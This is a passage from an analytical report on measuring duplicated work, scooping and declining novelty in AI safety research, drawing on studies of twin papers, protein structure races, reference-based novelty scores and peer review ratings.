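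Even the corrected figure would not be a rate of twin papers, because teams can bring the same concept into the field without writing the same paper. The five papers that introduced "triglyceride" include one on lung development in rats and one on diet and metabolic syndrome in Samoan adults. Those that introduced "metabolites" include a model of how the pancreas secretes insulin and a study of diet in fruit flies. The words were not new to science either. Painter and colleagues state that a word counts as new only because their collection had not contained it before, so the result depends on how they built the collection.

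In safety research, the method would detect several teams borrowing a technique from another field in the same year. It would miss teams that gave the same technique different names, which is common when an idea is new, and teams that had the same idea about something already named.

### Papers that others cite together

*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) uses later citations to identify twin papers, which report the same discovery. It builds on the sociologist Susan Cozzens's observation that teams who make the same discovery have to share the credit, and that citations show this sharing. If later authors keep citing the same two papers side by side in one parenthesis, they probably regard both as sources for the same finding.

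Bikard's program searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for such pairs and found 10,927. To qualify, each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and the full text of at least three papers citing both had to be available. For each pair, he supplied four measures of similarity: how often later papers cite the two together, how similar their texts are, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Users of the data can choose how similar two papers must be to count.

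The 10,927 pairs can't be converted into a rate because nobody has published how many papers met the citation and full-text requirements. The pairs contain at most 21,854 of the 29.3 million papers then in PubMed, or 0.07 percent, but most of those papers may not have been eligible. If only one in a hundred was, the pairs could account for up to 7.5 percent of the eligible papers.

Relying on the judgement of later scientists is attractive because they know the field better than a bibliometrician does. But citations take years to accumulate, so the method would exclude much of a literature as young as safety research. It also can't find a twin that everyone ignored, even though a forgotten paper is as much duplicated work as a famous one. And authors sometimes cite two papers together because each supports half of a sentence, rather than because they share an idea.

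### What authors disclose

Many authors identify overlapping papers in a passage headed "concurrent work". For example, *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026), a quantum cryptography paper, describes four of them. Two prove versions of a theorem in the 2026 paper, one with an efficient procedure and the other without. None of the four covers copy-protection, which the 2026 paper also studies. A reader learns more from such a passage than from a similarity score, because specialists have already compared the results.

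A program can search full texts for phrases such as "concurrent work", "independently" and "in parallel with us", and people can then read the passages it finds. This method misses any overlap that authors didn't know about. Authors also have reasons to slant their descriptions, since calling another paper "concurrent" protects their claim to have had the idea themselves, and stressing the differences makes their own paper seem more novel. Authors often add these passages in later versions, so a search of first versions will miss them.

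### Similar texts, then human readers

Embeddings are the practical way to narrow the search for twins that nobody has cited or acknowledged. The analyst embeds each abstract, computes the cosine similarity for every pair within the chosen period, removes pairs that share an author, and ranks the rest. People then read the top pairs and write down each paper's central claim, method and result before deciding whether the papers match. For each match, they also check citations, acknowledgements and earlier public versions.

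The ranking saves labour, because the tracker's safety papers from 2026 form almost half a million pairs, and reading them all at five minutes a pair would take one person about twenty working years. The human step is just as necessary, since abstracts were a poor guide to full texts in the AAAI-26 check.

The method does worst when twin papers use different vocabularies, as the papers on population genetics and on topics in text did. The same problem would affect pairs with one paper in AI safety and the other in AI ethics. Building embeddings from citations instead of words doesn't solve it because, according to R&D World, that approach can't detect simultaneous discoveries in communities that never cite each other.

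To estimate how many twins a search has missed, an analyst can compare two methods. Suppose the embedding search finds 40 twin pairs, the search for "concurrent work" finds 30, and 20 pairs appear in both. The embedding search has then found 20 of the 30 pairs that authors disclosed, or two-thirds. If it also finds two-thirds of the pairs that nobody disclosed, the true total is 40 ÷ ⅔, or 60, and the two methods together missed ten. This estimate is probably too low, because both methods more easily find pairs whose papers closely resemble each other. Reading a random sample of lower-ranked pairs would help check it.

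### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

The definition can be hard to apply, as a well-known case from interpretability shows. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them difficult to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that re-describes the model's internal activity using many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

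Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October, 19 days later. The teams shared no authors, and both concluded that sparse autoencoders find features in a language model that are easier to interpret than its neurons. A project of that size takes far longer than 19 days, so the Anthropic team must have done most of its work before the other paper appeared.

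Under a narrow definition, the two papers are not twins. Cunningham and colleagues worked with small open models that had several layers, scored the features automatically, and used them to trace which ones caused the model's behaviour on a simple grammatical task. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model in much greater detail. They broke a layer of 512 neurons down into more than 4,000 features, had people rate them, and tested whether similar features turned up in a second, separately trained model. Someone who had read one paper would still have learned a good deal from the other. Their agreement was also useful because it showed that the method did not depend on one model or one team's code.

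The two papers are also only partly independent. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted an interim report in which sparse autoencoders recovered known features from artificial data. Sharkey was an author of the September paper, and the Anthropic team cited the report, so both teams were taking an obvious next step from the same public source. Members of the September team also posted early results from a language model on the forum LessWrong in July 2023. Measured from that post, the gap is about three months instead of 19 days.

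A count of safety papers could easily miss the pair. Anthropic published its paper on its own website, so it is not in conference proceedings and might not appear in an OpenAlex search. The other paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, so a corpus that used conference dates would put it in the wrong year. Bikard's method would probably have found them, since later papers on sparse autoencoders commonly cite the two together.

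### Two proofs from the same AI model

The clearest recent example of near-simultaneous papers comes from quantum cryptography. Unclonable encryption turns a message into a quantum state that nobody can split into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. If the message is a single bit, two attackers can always both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess. Researchers wanted an efficient scheme that provably kept the attackers' success rate very close to one half without extra assumptions.

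In July 2026 two teams submitted such a proof on the same day. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. California time. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that neither paper was public when a student who knew both sides noticed the overlap.

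The overlap was almost total. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls the two constructions and proofs "essentially identical". In his scheme the key selects one of 4ⁿ − 1 measurements on n quantum bits, and the message determines whether the result is plus or minus. The chance that both cheats succeed is at most

½ + ½ √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

which for 20 quantum bits exceeds one half by only about 0.0005. He found one substantive difference between the papers, in the proof of a single lemma. The three researchers later combined their work, as Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, explain, and the combined paper includes both proofs of the lemma. A second proof is roughly what the second team added.

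Both teams used the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both credit it with finding the construction and the proof. Ragavan ran it in two-hour rounds, reviewed its progress and steered it towards simpler techniques, and it found a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions. The question also came from the same place, an institute in Berkeley where Ragavan and Sahai had both heard it posed earlier that month.

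The two discoveries were independent in the sense that matters for credit, since neither team knew of the other's proof, and the pair meets all four conditions of the definition. But they were not statistically independent, because both teams put the same question to the same model. The model had presumably learned from literature that included a closely related scheme, already published by other cryptographers. Ananth remembered having seen that scheme just before he and Sahai posted their paper. The two successes are therefore weaker evidence that many researchers were close to the idea than two unaided proofs would have been. They are also weaker confirmation that the proof is right, since one model could make the same mistake twice. Both teams checked the proof themselves, and Ragavan also released code that lets a computer verify the main argument.

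Scientific American quotes Ananth as saying that when people hear of an open problem, they now first "see if GPT solves it". If this practice spreads, the null model will need another term. Suppose ten teams hear the same question at a talk and each has an even chance of getting a proof from GPT. The expected number of twin pairs is 45 × ¼, or about 11. Those twins would be weak evidence about whether the field had run out of ideas. They would also waste less human effort than twins used to, since Ragavan finished about two weeks after the idea first came up, on a problem he had tried and failed to solve a couple of years before.

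Faster work also shortens the period within which two papers can safely count as simultaneous. Before the end of July, three other cryptographers had extended the result from one bit to messages of any length. Ananth and colleagues list that paper as a follow-up, but it would count as simultaneous under any limit of a month or more. Authors' labels don't always resolve such cases. Ananth and colleagues describe another July paper, by Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi, as concurrent and independent, while *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* describes the same paper as generalising Ananth and Sahai's proof. Both descriptions may be accurate about different parts of the paper.

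Because of the merger, Ragavan is now an author of both his own preprint and the combined paper that replaced Ananth and Sahai's. Researchers who count twins but exclude pairs with a shared author would miss this pair if they used only the latest version of each paper, so they also need the author lists of the first versions.

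## Measuring scooping and duplicated work that is never published

A count of twin papers misses teams that drop or redirect a project after a rival publishes first. Suppose 100 teams each start a project, and rivals publish first on ten of them. Of those ten teams, four give up, three change direction and publish something different, and three publish anyway. The other 90 publish as planned. The result is 96 papers, of which three (3.1 percent) visibly repeat someone else's idea, although 10 percent of the teams were scooped. A scooping rate must therefore be calculated over all projects started, including those that produced no paper.

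### What scientists remember

The simplest way to learn about such projects is to ask researchers. In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the United States. As Clancy reports, 63 percent said that another scientist had anticipated their work at least once in their careers, and 16 percent said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2 percent, or about 23 people, said it had already happened on their current project.

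The two figures are compatible because a small risk per project adds up over a career of many projects. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles the 1.2 percent to get a risk of about 2.5 percent per project. At that rate, a scientist would have a 63 percent chance of losing priority at least once after about 39 projects.

The estimate of 2.5 percent may well be too low. The question covered only a scientist's "current project", so it missed projects that scientists had abandoned after losing priority and never published. Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974) also found that competition led scientists to be secretive about their research, which makes duplicated work more likely, and to switch specialties, which makes duplication harder to trace.

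### Races to solve the same protein

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, observed these projects without relying on memory. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, and nearly all journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The deposit stays confidential until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the database releases the structure after a year. The database therefore includes work that a team finished but never published.

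Hill and Stein treated two structures as the same problem if the database had grouped their proteins as at least 50 percent similar in amino acid sequence. A team lost a race if a rival's structure became public after the team had deposited its own but before its own became public. Because the losing team had already deposited its work, it could not have used the winner's structure. Hill and Stein left out the most complex proteins, papers that reported 15 or more structures, and races decided by less than two weeks.

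In one of these races, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University studied how the enzyme P450cam binds to a partner protein. Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June, while Leiden's paper was still under review. The Leiden team added a note that Irvine had found an "essentially identical" arrangement of the two proteins.

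Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 4.9 percent. The scooping rate is about half of that because every race has a winner. The 1,668 losers made up 2.5 percent of all projects, and they slightly outnumber the races because some races had three or more teams. Hill and Stein also give a scooping rate of 2.9 percent, based on a sample with 636 more projects. The two rates would be consistent if the extra projects came from races that Hill and Stein had otherwise excluded, since about half of those projects would have lost too.

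The 3 percent figure covers only teams that lost to a rival after finishing. Most deposits also record when the team collected its data, which let Hill and Stein identify teams that had data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's became public. Among projects with usable dates, 1,778 teams lost at this earlier stage and 979 lost after depositing. If that ratio held for the whole database, about 7 percent of projects would have lost at one stage or the other. This rough estimate still leaves out teams that gave up without depositing anything.

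Clancy uses the scooping rate to estimate how replaceable a typical project is. Suppose a project takes a year and has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being scooped in that time. If the team drops the idea and the yearly risk stays the same, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will publish it in the next 20 years. This suggests that few projects are redundant, but the calculation treats all ideas alike, as Clancy acknowledges, and competition is stronger for some than for others. Structures in Hill and Stein's races averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other structures, so the races were mostly over problems that other scientists cared about.

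### What losing costs, and how teams respond

Coming second hurt these teams less than economic models of research races usually assume. The winners published 88 percent of their projects, and losing reduced the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points. (Hill and Stein's introduction gives this as 2.6 percent, but the relative fall is 3 percent.) The losers received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, which left them with 44 percent of the pair's total. Much of the citation gap came from publishing in less prominent journals, and it shrank to 4 percent when Hill and Stein controlled for the journal.

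Most of the penalty probably came from losing the race, rather than from the winners being stronger teams. The winners were somewhat more likely to come from top universities, but the technical quality of the two sides' structures was nearly the same, and adjusting for the teams' characteristics hardly changed the results.

The penalty measures lost credit and is a poor measure of wasted effort. A second structure may receive 79 percent as many citations as the first and still add little beyond confirmation, because later authors often credit both teams. A missing paper is also weak evidence of scooping. A quarter of the structures outside any race had no associated paper, so teams must often leave work unpublished for other reasons.

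Teams that lost before depositing had more room to respond. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer to get from data to release than teams that lost after depositing. They put more structures into their papers, and their titles were less likely to include "structure" and more likely to include "function", "mechanism" or "analysis". They also more often used a technique that starts from a known structure to solve a similar one, which suggests that they learned from the winner. Part of the work behind these papers duplicated the winner's, but a search for similar texts could easily miss them. It would be equally wrong to count each project as entirely wasted.

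### How scientists misjudge the risk

In 2019 Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and 822 replied. The table compares their average answers with the records. The last column is closer to the situation in the survey because it covers only races in which at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the losing team was beaten soon after depositing.

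| | Scientists' estimate | All projects or races | Comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing priority before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Even against the comparable cases, the scientists overestimated the risk more than threefold. (A draft, Hill and Stein (2023), gave their estimate as 25 percent, based on 915 replies.) Hill and Stein suggest that the scientists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein. Only 9.1 percent of the people contacted replied, and those who worried about scooping may have been more likely to reply. Either way, asking safety researchers how crowded their topic feels would be a poor substitute for asking what happened to their projects.

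### Why the rate may differ in safety research

Teams studying the same protein are looking for the same shape, and teams use one method to solve 91 percent of structures. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage's effect on employment can use different settings and methods, so the first doesn't necessarily scoop the second. Most safety questions seem closer to the economics example. The two sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 shared a central idea, but each contained much that the other lacked. A safety study should therefore measure how much of a project another team had already done, because a yes-or-no measure would hide most of the variation.

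Fast publication also lowers the rate. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated their findings before journal publication, whereas safety researchers often post preprints. Suppose that 2.5 percent of teams lose priority during a four-month gap between finishing and publishing. If the gap were two weeks, only about 0.3 percent would lose priority during it, even with as many teams working on the same problem. A low rate of such losses in safety research could simply reflect fast posting. More teams would learn about a rival midway through their own projects, and each would have less finished work to lose.

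Conference rules influence whether a scooped team publishes. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide treats papers as contemporaneous if a peer-reviewed venue published them within the previous two months. The submission deadline was 24 September 2025, so authors did not have to compare their work with papers published on or after 24 July. They also did not have to compare it with work available only as a preprint, whatever its age, so a team could submit an idea in September without comparing it to a preprint of the same idea from January.

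Such a rule reduces the penalty for coming second, so it probably leads to fewer abandoned projects and more twin papers. *PLoS Biology* goes further and considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. An analyst who compares fields or years by their twin papers alone could mistake the effect of a more lenient rule for an increase in duplicated effort. The ICLR rule also makes it harder to judge independence, because authors who don't mention a rival's preprint may still have read it. Its two-month limit shouldn't be used as the limit in a twin count, because it runs from publication at a peer-reviewed venue and not from when the idea became public.

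### Three feasible studies of safety projects

Nobody has built a Protein Data Bank for safety research, but three kinds of records could supply part of what it offers.

The most complete measure would be a survey that asks researchers to list every project they started in a given year. For each project, they would give the start date and say whether they published it, abandoned it or changed its direction. They would also say whether another team had published overlapping work and, if so, when they found out and how many months they had spent on the project by then. The survey should cover all projects started in a year, rather than each researcher's current project, because long projects are overrepresented among those under way at any moment. Co-authors would need to name their projects so that the analyst could count each one only once.

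Such a survey could estimate a rate for the field, but comparing topics would be difficult. If 2.5 percent of projects lose priority, a survey of 400 projects will find only about ten cases. The survey would need about 900 projects from each topic to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 2.5 percent from one of 5 percent at the 5 percent significance level. The conference tracker lists only 657 papers since 2019 on interpretability, its largest topic. Projects outnumber conference papers, but there are probably still too few to compare smaller topics reliably. Asking how many months of work overlapped would yield more information from a small sample than counting scooped projects.

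Submission records on OpenReview, the website that ICLR and NeurIPS use for peer review, come closest to Hill and Stein's design. A conference deadline can serve as the deposit date. If two teams submit the same idea for the same deadline, and neither has made it public before then, they probably finished independently. An analyst could then track what happens to both papers, and to submissions whose idea another team published as a preprint after the deadline. The denominator would be all safety submissions for that deadline. The analyst could trace rejected papers too, since under its 2027 policies ICLR expects authors to be willing to associate themselves publicly with a submission whatever the outcome.

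OpenReview provides weaker evidence than the protein database that teams worked independently. OpenReview reviewers see the whole submission, whereas journal reviewers saw only a receipt for a confidential protein structure. NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to use ideas from submissions that are not yet public, but an analyst can't check that they all comply. Deadlines also bunch submissions together, so their timestamps don't show who finished first. Searching anonymous submissions for the word "concurrently" can mislead too, because NeurIPS tells authors to cite their own unpublished submissions in the form "Anonymous et al. concurrently show", and those passages would point to overlap within one team. The most serious problem is that the records omit every project that a team dropped before submission.

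Funders and fellowship programmes hold records that start earlier, because a dated project proposal describes an idea before anyone knows whether it will work. For each funded project, a programme could check whether another team published the idea before the planned end date and ask what the grantee did next. Comparing all the proposals from one application round, including the rejected ones, would also show how often people independently propose the same idea. The scooping rate should include rejected proposals only if the applicants went ahead without the grant.

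Counting only funded projects would probably understate duplication, because a funder that receives two similar proposals may choose only one. It would also miss most research inside AI companies, which has no outside funder. A funding programme could keep proposals confidential by matching them itself and publishing only the totals.

### Failed projects that others repeat

Karl and colleagues worried less about scooping, which requires somebody to succeed and publish, than about teams repeating one another's unpublished failures. They compared machine learning to "a reinforcement learning algorithm without negative feedback", meaning a system that learns by trial and error but gets feedback only on its successes.

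Simple arithmetic shows how large the loss could be. Suppose an idea doesn't work and ten teams would try it one after another. Each team publishes its failure with probability q, and a published failure stops every later team. The expected number of attempts is

(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / q

About eight teams try the idea if 5 percent of failures are published, about three if 30 percent are, and only the first team if all of them are. Nobody knows this percentage for safety research.

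Some of those repeated attempts may be worth making, because a sound idea can fail through a bug or a poor choice of settings. Suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and each attempt at a sound idea works 60 percent of the time. The first attempt then has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure, the second has a 17 percent chance, and after two failures, the third has an 8 percent chance. The second attempt could easily be worthwhile, and it would be more useful still if the first team had published its failure, since the second team could then avoid the same mistake.

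Researchers may have the least reason to publish failures in crowded topics, where publishing them would help most. Karl and colleagues cite a game-theoretic study in which both society and the competing researchers prefer negative results to be published, as long as competition isn't too fierce. With more teams on a topic, more are likely to repeat a failure, but each also has more reason to keep its rivals uninformed.

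NeurIPS now lets authors submit a paper under the heading "Negative Results" if its main contribution is in understanding the result, and it expects the bar to be high. A team that can explain why a promising method failed may clear that bar, but a team that tried something for six weeks and stopped probably won't. Counting these papers would therefore miss most failures.

A project survey or a funder's records could capture more unpublished failed projects if the researchers describe what they tried. An analyst could then look for separate teams that failed at the same thing. Coverage would need to be high, because a random third of the failed projects would contain only about a ninth of the pairs that duplicate each other.

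## Scoring novelty from reference lists, new terms and reviewers' judgements

Twin papers and scooped projects involve teams working on the same idea at the same time. The papers on a topic can also add less each year to what was already known, and researchers use novelty scores to look for this decline. They calculate the scores from a paper's reference list, its vocabulary, or ratings by people or language models that have read it. The evidence on these methods comes from biomedicine, machine learning and science as a whole. Nobody appears to have compared any of these scores with expert opinion on safety papers.

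### Unusual combinations in reference lists

Much new research joins pieces of existing knowledge that people seldom put together, and a reference list is a rough record of those pieces. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this idea to 17.9 million papers from all fields. They took every pair of works in each reference list and noted which two journals the works came from. To estimate how often chance would bring the same journals together, they swapped citation links between papers at random, keeping the number of references each paper made and the number of citations it received. Each pair of journals then gets the score

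z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If two journals appear together 100 times on average in the random networks, with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 times in real papers, their z-score is −4. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a common pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a rare one. A paper's novelty score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' z-scores. A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs, so its novelty score is roughly the 19th lowest z-score. About 41 percent of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had novelty scores below zero.

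Lee, Walsh and Wang later replaced the random swapping with a simple ratio. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references*, call the result U:

commonness = (N_AB × N) / (N_A × N_B)

U = −ln(10th-percentile commonness)

N is the number of reference pairs across all papers from one year, N_A and N_B are the numbers that include journal A and journal B, and N_AB is the number that include both. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include A and 4,000 include B. By chance, 40 pairs would include both. If 20 do, the commonness is 0.5, and a paper whose 10th-percentile commonness is 0.5 has a U of 0.69. A higher U means a more novel paper.

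Wang, Veugelers and Stephan proposed a different score in 2017, which Bornmann and colleagues call W. It counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gives more weight to journals that are far apart:

W = Σ (1 − cos_AB)

The cosine compares the journals that A and B had each been cited alongside in the previous three years. As *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) explains, two journals are easier to combine when they have "common friends". Suppose A had been cited 8, 6 and 0 times alongside three other journals, and B had been cited 0, 6 and 8 times alongside the same three. The cosine is 0.36, so the new pair adds 0.64 to W. If B's counts were 6, 8 and 0, the cosine would be 0.96 and the pair would add 0.04.

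### What happens when most references are preprints

Both scores treat a paper's journal as a marker of its subject. This assumption is reasonable for the 15,613 journals that Uzzi et al. used, which can form about 122 million pairs, but poor for safety research, where many references are to arXiv preprints or papers from a few large conferences. A safety paper that cites one preprint on game theory and another on image recognition combines two distant subjects, but the scores record only a pairing of arXiv with itself.

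Suppose a paper has 40 references, 30 of them labelled as arXiv. Of its 780 pairs of references, 435 are between two arXiv references, 300 are between arXiv and another venue, and only 45 don't include arXiv. The 10th percentile falls at about the 78th most unusual pair, so a pair that includes arXiv would set the score even if those 45 were the most unusual of all.

W does even worse because twelve venues can form only 66 pairs, and each pair can be new only once. Papers would soon use up all the pairs and every later paper would score zero, so the average would fall even if the research were as inventive as ever. The score also requires that somebody cite the new pair again in the three years after publication. About three-quarters of the safety papers in the 2026 conference tracker date from 2025 or 2026, which is too recent for that test.

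Adding conference papers to the data doesn't solve this. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) included them for all fields and still found that papers mixing familiar and unusual references were more likely to be highly cited, but a result for science as a whole is weak evidence about a field with so few venues. A better fix is to replace venues with a finer unit. An analyst could label each reference by topic and score pairs of topics, or compare individual references using an overlap score described in *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025). That score divides the number of works two papers both cite by the number of distinct works that either cites. Two papers with 40 references each, ten of them shared, score 10/70, or 0.14. Either fix creates a new score, and existing evidence about U or W would not apply to it.

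### How well reference scores agree with experts

According to *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025), researchers have most often validated novelty scores indirectly, by checking whether they predict citations or match other indices. Uzzi et al. found that 9.1 percent of papers with mostly conventional references and a few unusual pairs reached the top 5 percent by citations, compared with 2.1 percent of papers with neither feature. Predicting citations is weak evidence that a score measures novelty. It could even be misleading in a crowded topic, where a routine paper has many potential citers.

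Bornmann and colleagues ran a more direct test on 23,206 biomedical papers published from 2013 to 2015. Experts had recommended all of them on the website F1000Prime and could attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". The table shows the change in the expected number of tags when a paper's score rises by one standard deviation.

| Tag | U | W |
|---|---|---|
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% |
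| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% |
| Hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% |
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7% |

Bornmann and colleagues recommend U because it moves in the right direction every time, but the agreement is weak. For the "new finding" tag, the model's pseudo R², a rough measure of how much of the variation it accounts for, is 0.33 percent. That tag was on 70 percent of the papers, so it didn't separate them well, but even for drug targets the figure is only 2.8 percent. U may be of some use for comparing thousands of papers, but it is almost useless for judging a single paper.

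W mostly fails the test, although the test may be unfair. The study lists W scores as low as −153, but the published formula can't produce a negative number from citation counts, so the study must have calculated W differently.

Unusual references also overlap with interdisciplinary ones, as *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023) points out. A safety paper that borrows a little from law or biology may score well on U without containing a new idea. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) reports that a score based on papers' text agreed with experts' tags better than the Uzzi score did, which is a reason to use text to measure novelty.

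### New words and phrases

*Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 75.3 million papers from all fields, published between 1901 and 2023, for words and noun phrases that no earlier paper had used. It ignored terms that only one paper ever used. About 7 percent of papers introduced a new word, 25 percent a new phrase, and 65 percent a new pairing of existing phrases.

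A second version of the score adds later use. If a paper introduces n new terms, and uᵢ later papers reuse term i, its score is

(1 + u₁) + (1 + u₂) + … + (1 + uₙ)

A paper that introduces two phrases, one reused in 30 later papers and the other in a single later paper, scores 31 + 2 = 33. The 1986 paper that introduced "polymerase chain reaction" scores over 116,000 for that phrase alone.

Scoring papers by their new terms can reward a renamed method and miss a new finding. Suppose a team unknowingly reinvents activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity, and calls it "latent nudging". If 12 later papers adopt the name, the team's paper scores 13. Suppose another team discovers that activation steering stops working in larger models. Its paper scores 0 because every phrase in the abstract already exists. The first mistake is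 realistic, as the renamed methods among the AAAI-26 submissions show. Counting new pairings of terms would give the second paper some credit if no earlier abstract had mentioned steering and larger models together, but it would also credit the many papers that merely apply a known method to another model.

A language model could reduce the first problem by matching each new phrase to older descriptions of the same thing before the analyst counts it. The comparison should also include work from well outside AI safety. Otherwise, terms borrowed from other fields would look new, as "triglyceride" did in evolutionary medicine.

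Arts and colleagues tested their measures on 584 papers that had led to Nobel prizes, each paired with an ordinary paper from the same journal, year and subfield. The count of new phrases separated the two groups better than any other score that can be calculated at publication. Once they controlled for factors such as text length and number of references, the Uzzi score, the Wang score and the distance between a paper's embedding and those of earlier papers did not separate the groups at all. The new phrases in the prize papers were usually relevant to the prizewinning work, as 92 percent of them also appeared in the Nobel Foundation's official documents or the laureates' lectures.

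For a quarter of the 234 prizes, none of the associated papers introduced a new phrase. The measures missed the papers behind the 2004 chemistry prize, which was for discovering how cells mark proteins for destruction.

Nobel papers are also the easy case. Testing the crowding claim means telling modestly original papers from repetitive ones. A second test in the same study came closer to this by comparing 34,428 literature reviews with ordinary papers, on the assumption that reviews introduce fewer ideas. The measures worked less well there, and Arts and colleagues suggest this is because most ordinary papers aren't very novel either.

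Shared wording can reveal links between papers that citations miss. In an earlier version of the study, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) found that fewer than 1 percent of the papers that reused a new word or phrase cited the paper that had introduced it. An analyst who used only citations to trace the origins of ideas in safety research would probably miss most of these links.

### Reviewers' ratings

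Peer reviewers judge novelty directly, and in 2022 ICLR began asking them to score it. Reviewers rated each submission's "technical novelty and significance" from 1 to 4, and rated its "empirical novelty and significance" separately. Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper*, collected 3,376 papers from that year with their reviews. They averaged each paper's technical ratings and dropped papers whose reviewers differed by more than one point, leaving 2,432.

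| Average technical rating | Accepted | Rejected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 29 | 22 |
| 2 | 195 | 737 | 442 |
| 3 | 535 | 306 | 95 |
| 4 | 63 | 7 | 1 |

In safety research, these ratings would be useful for checking other measures of novelty, but not for measuring a trend. An analyst could pick out the safety submissions, calculate other novelty scores for them and see which ones match the reviewers' ratings. The 2023 reviews also included novelty ratings, but the analyst would need to confirm that the scale had the same wording before pooling the years. Even then, two adjacent years from before most of the field's growth can't show whether novelty has declined since.

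The sample would be small. The tracker lists only 101 accepted safety papers for 2023 across all three conferences, so ICLR's two years might supply a few dozen accepted papers and some more rejected ones. With 100 papers, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12, roughly the strength of the link between U and "new finding" in biomedicine, it would need about 540 papers.

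The scale also has faults. It combines novelty with significance, so a reviewer cannot clearly record that a replication is important but not new, and 95% of the papers averaged 2 or 3. Analysts should keep the papers on which reviewers disagreed, because dropping them makes the ratings look more reliable than they are.

The best evidence on how much reviewers disagree concerns overall scores and decisions, not novelty. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0 percent of them, compared with the 35.1 percent that random decisions would have produced. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A 2014 experiment with 166 papers had found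 25.9 percent disagreement.

The correlation between the two committees' average final scores was 0.586. Each paper had about four reviews, by Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, who counted them in public data. A standard formula relates the reliability R of an average of k reviewers to the reliability r of a single one:

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With R = 0.586 and k = 4, r is about 0.26, and about eleven reviewers would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.8. If novelty ratings are about as noisy as overall scores, even a perfect measure of novelty would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with the average of four reviewers. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore indicate a better measure than it would if the maximum were 1.

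Noise of this kind matters less for averages over many papers. The ratings in the ICLR table have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the average for 100 papers has a standard error of 0.06. Changes in reviewers' standards are a bigger problem, because averaging doesn't remove them. Reviewers who see the tenth paper on a technique may mark it down for being familiar, or they may get used to small steps and start calling them novel.

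### Language models as judges

Language models could rate thousands of papers by a single standard, if their ratings matched those of experts. Wu and colleagues had several models sort the ICLR papers into high and low novelty. Given only the methods text, GPT-4o classified 48 percent correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52 percent. Answering "low" every time would have been correct for 59 percent of the full set. In an earlier trial, ChatGPT gave papers the top novelty score regardless of the experts' judgements.

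Accuracy rose to 69 percent for both models when they read the reviewers' own sentences about novelty instead. A specially trained system that combined those sentences with ChatGPT's summary of the method reached 84 percent. A program can therefore recover a reviewer's rating from the reviewer's words, but this approach can't be used on a paper that nobody has reviewed.

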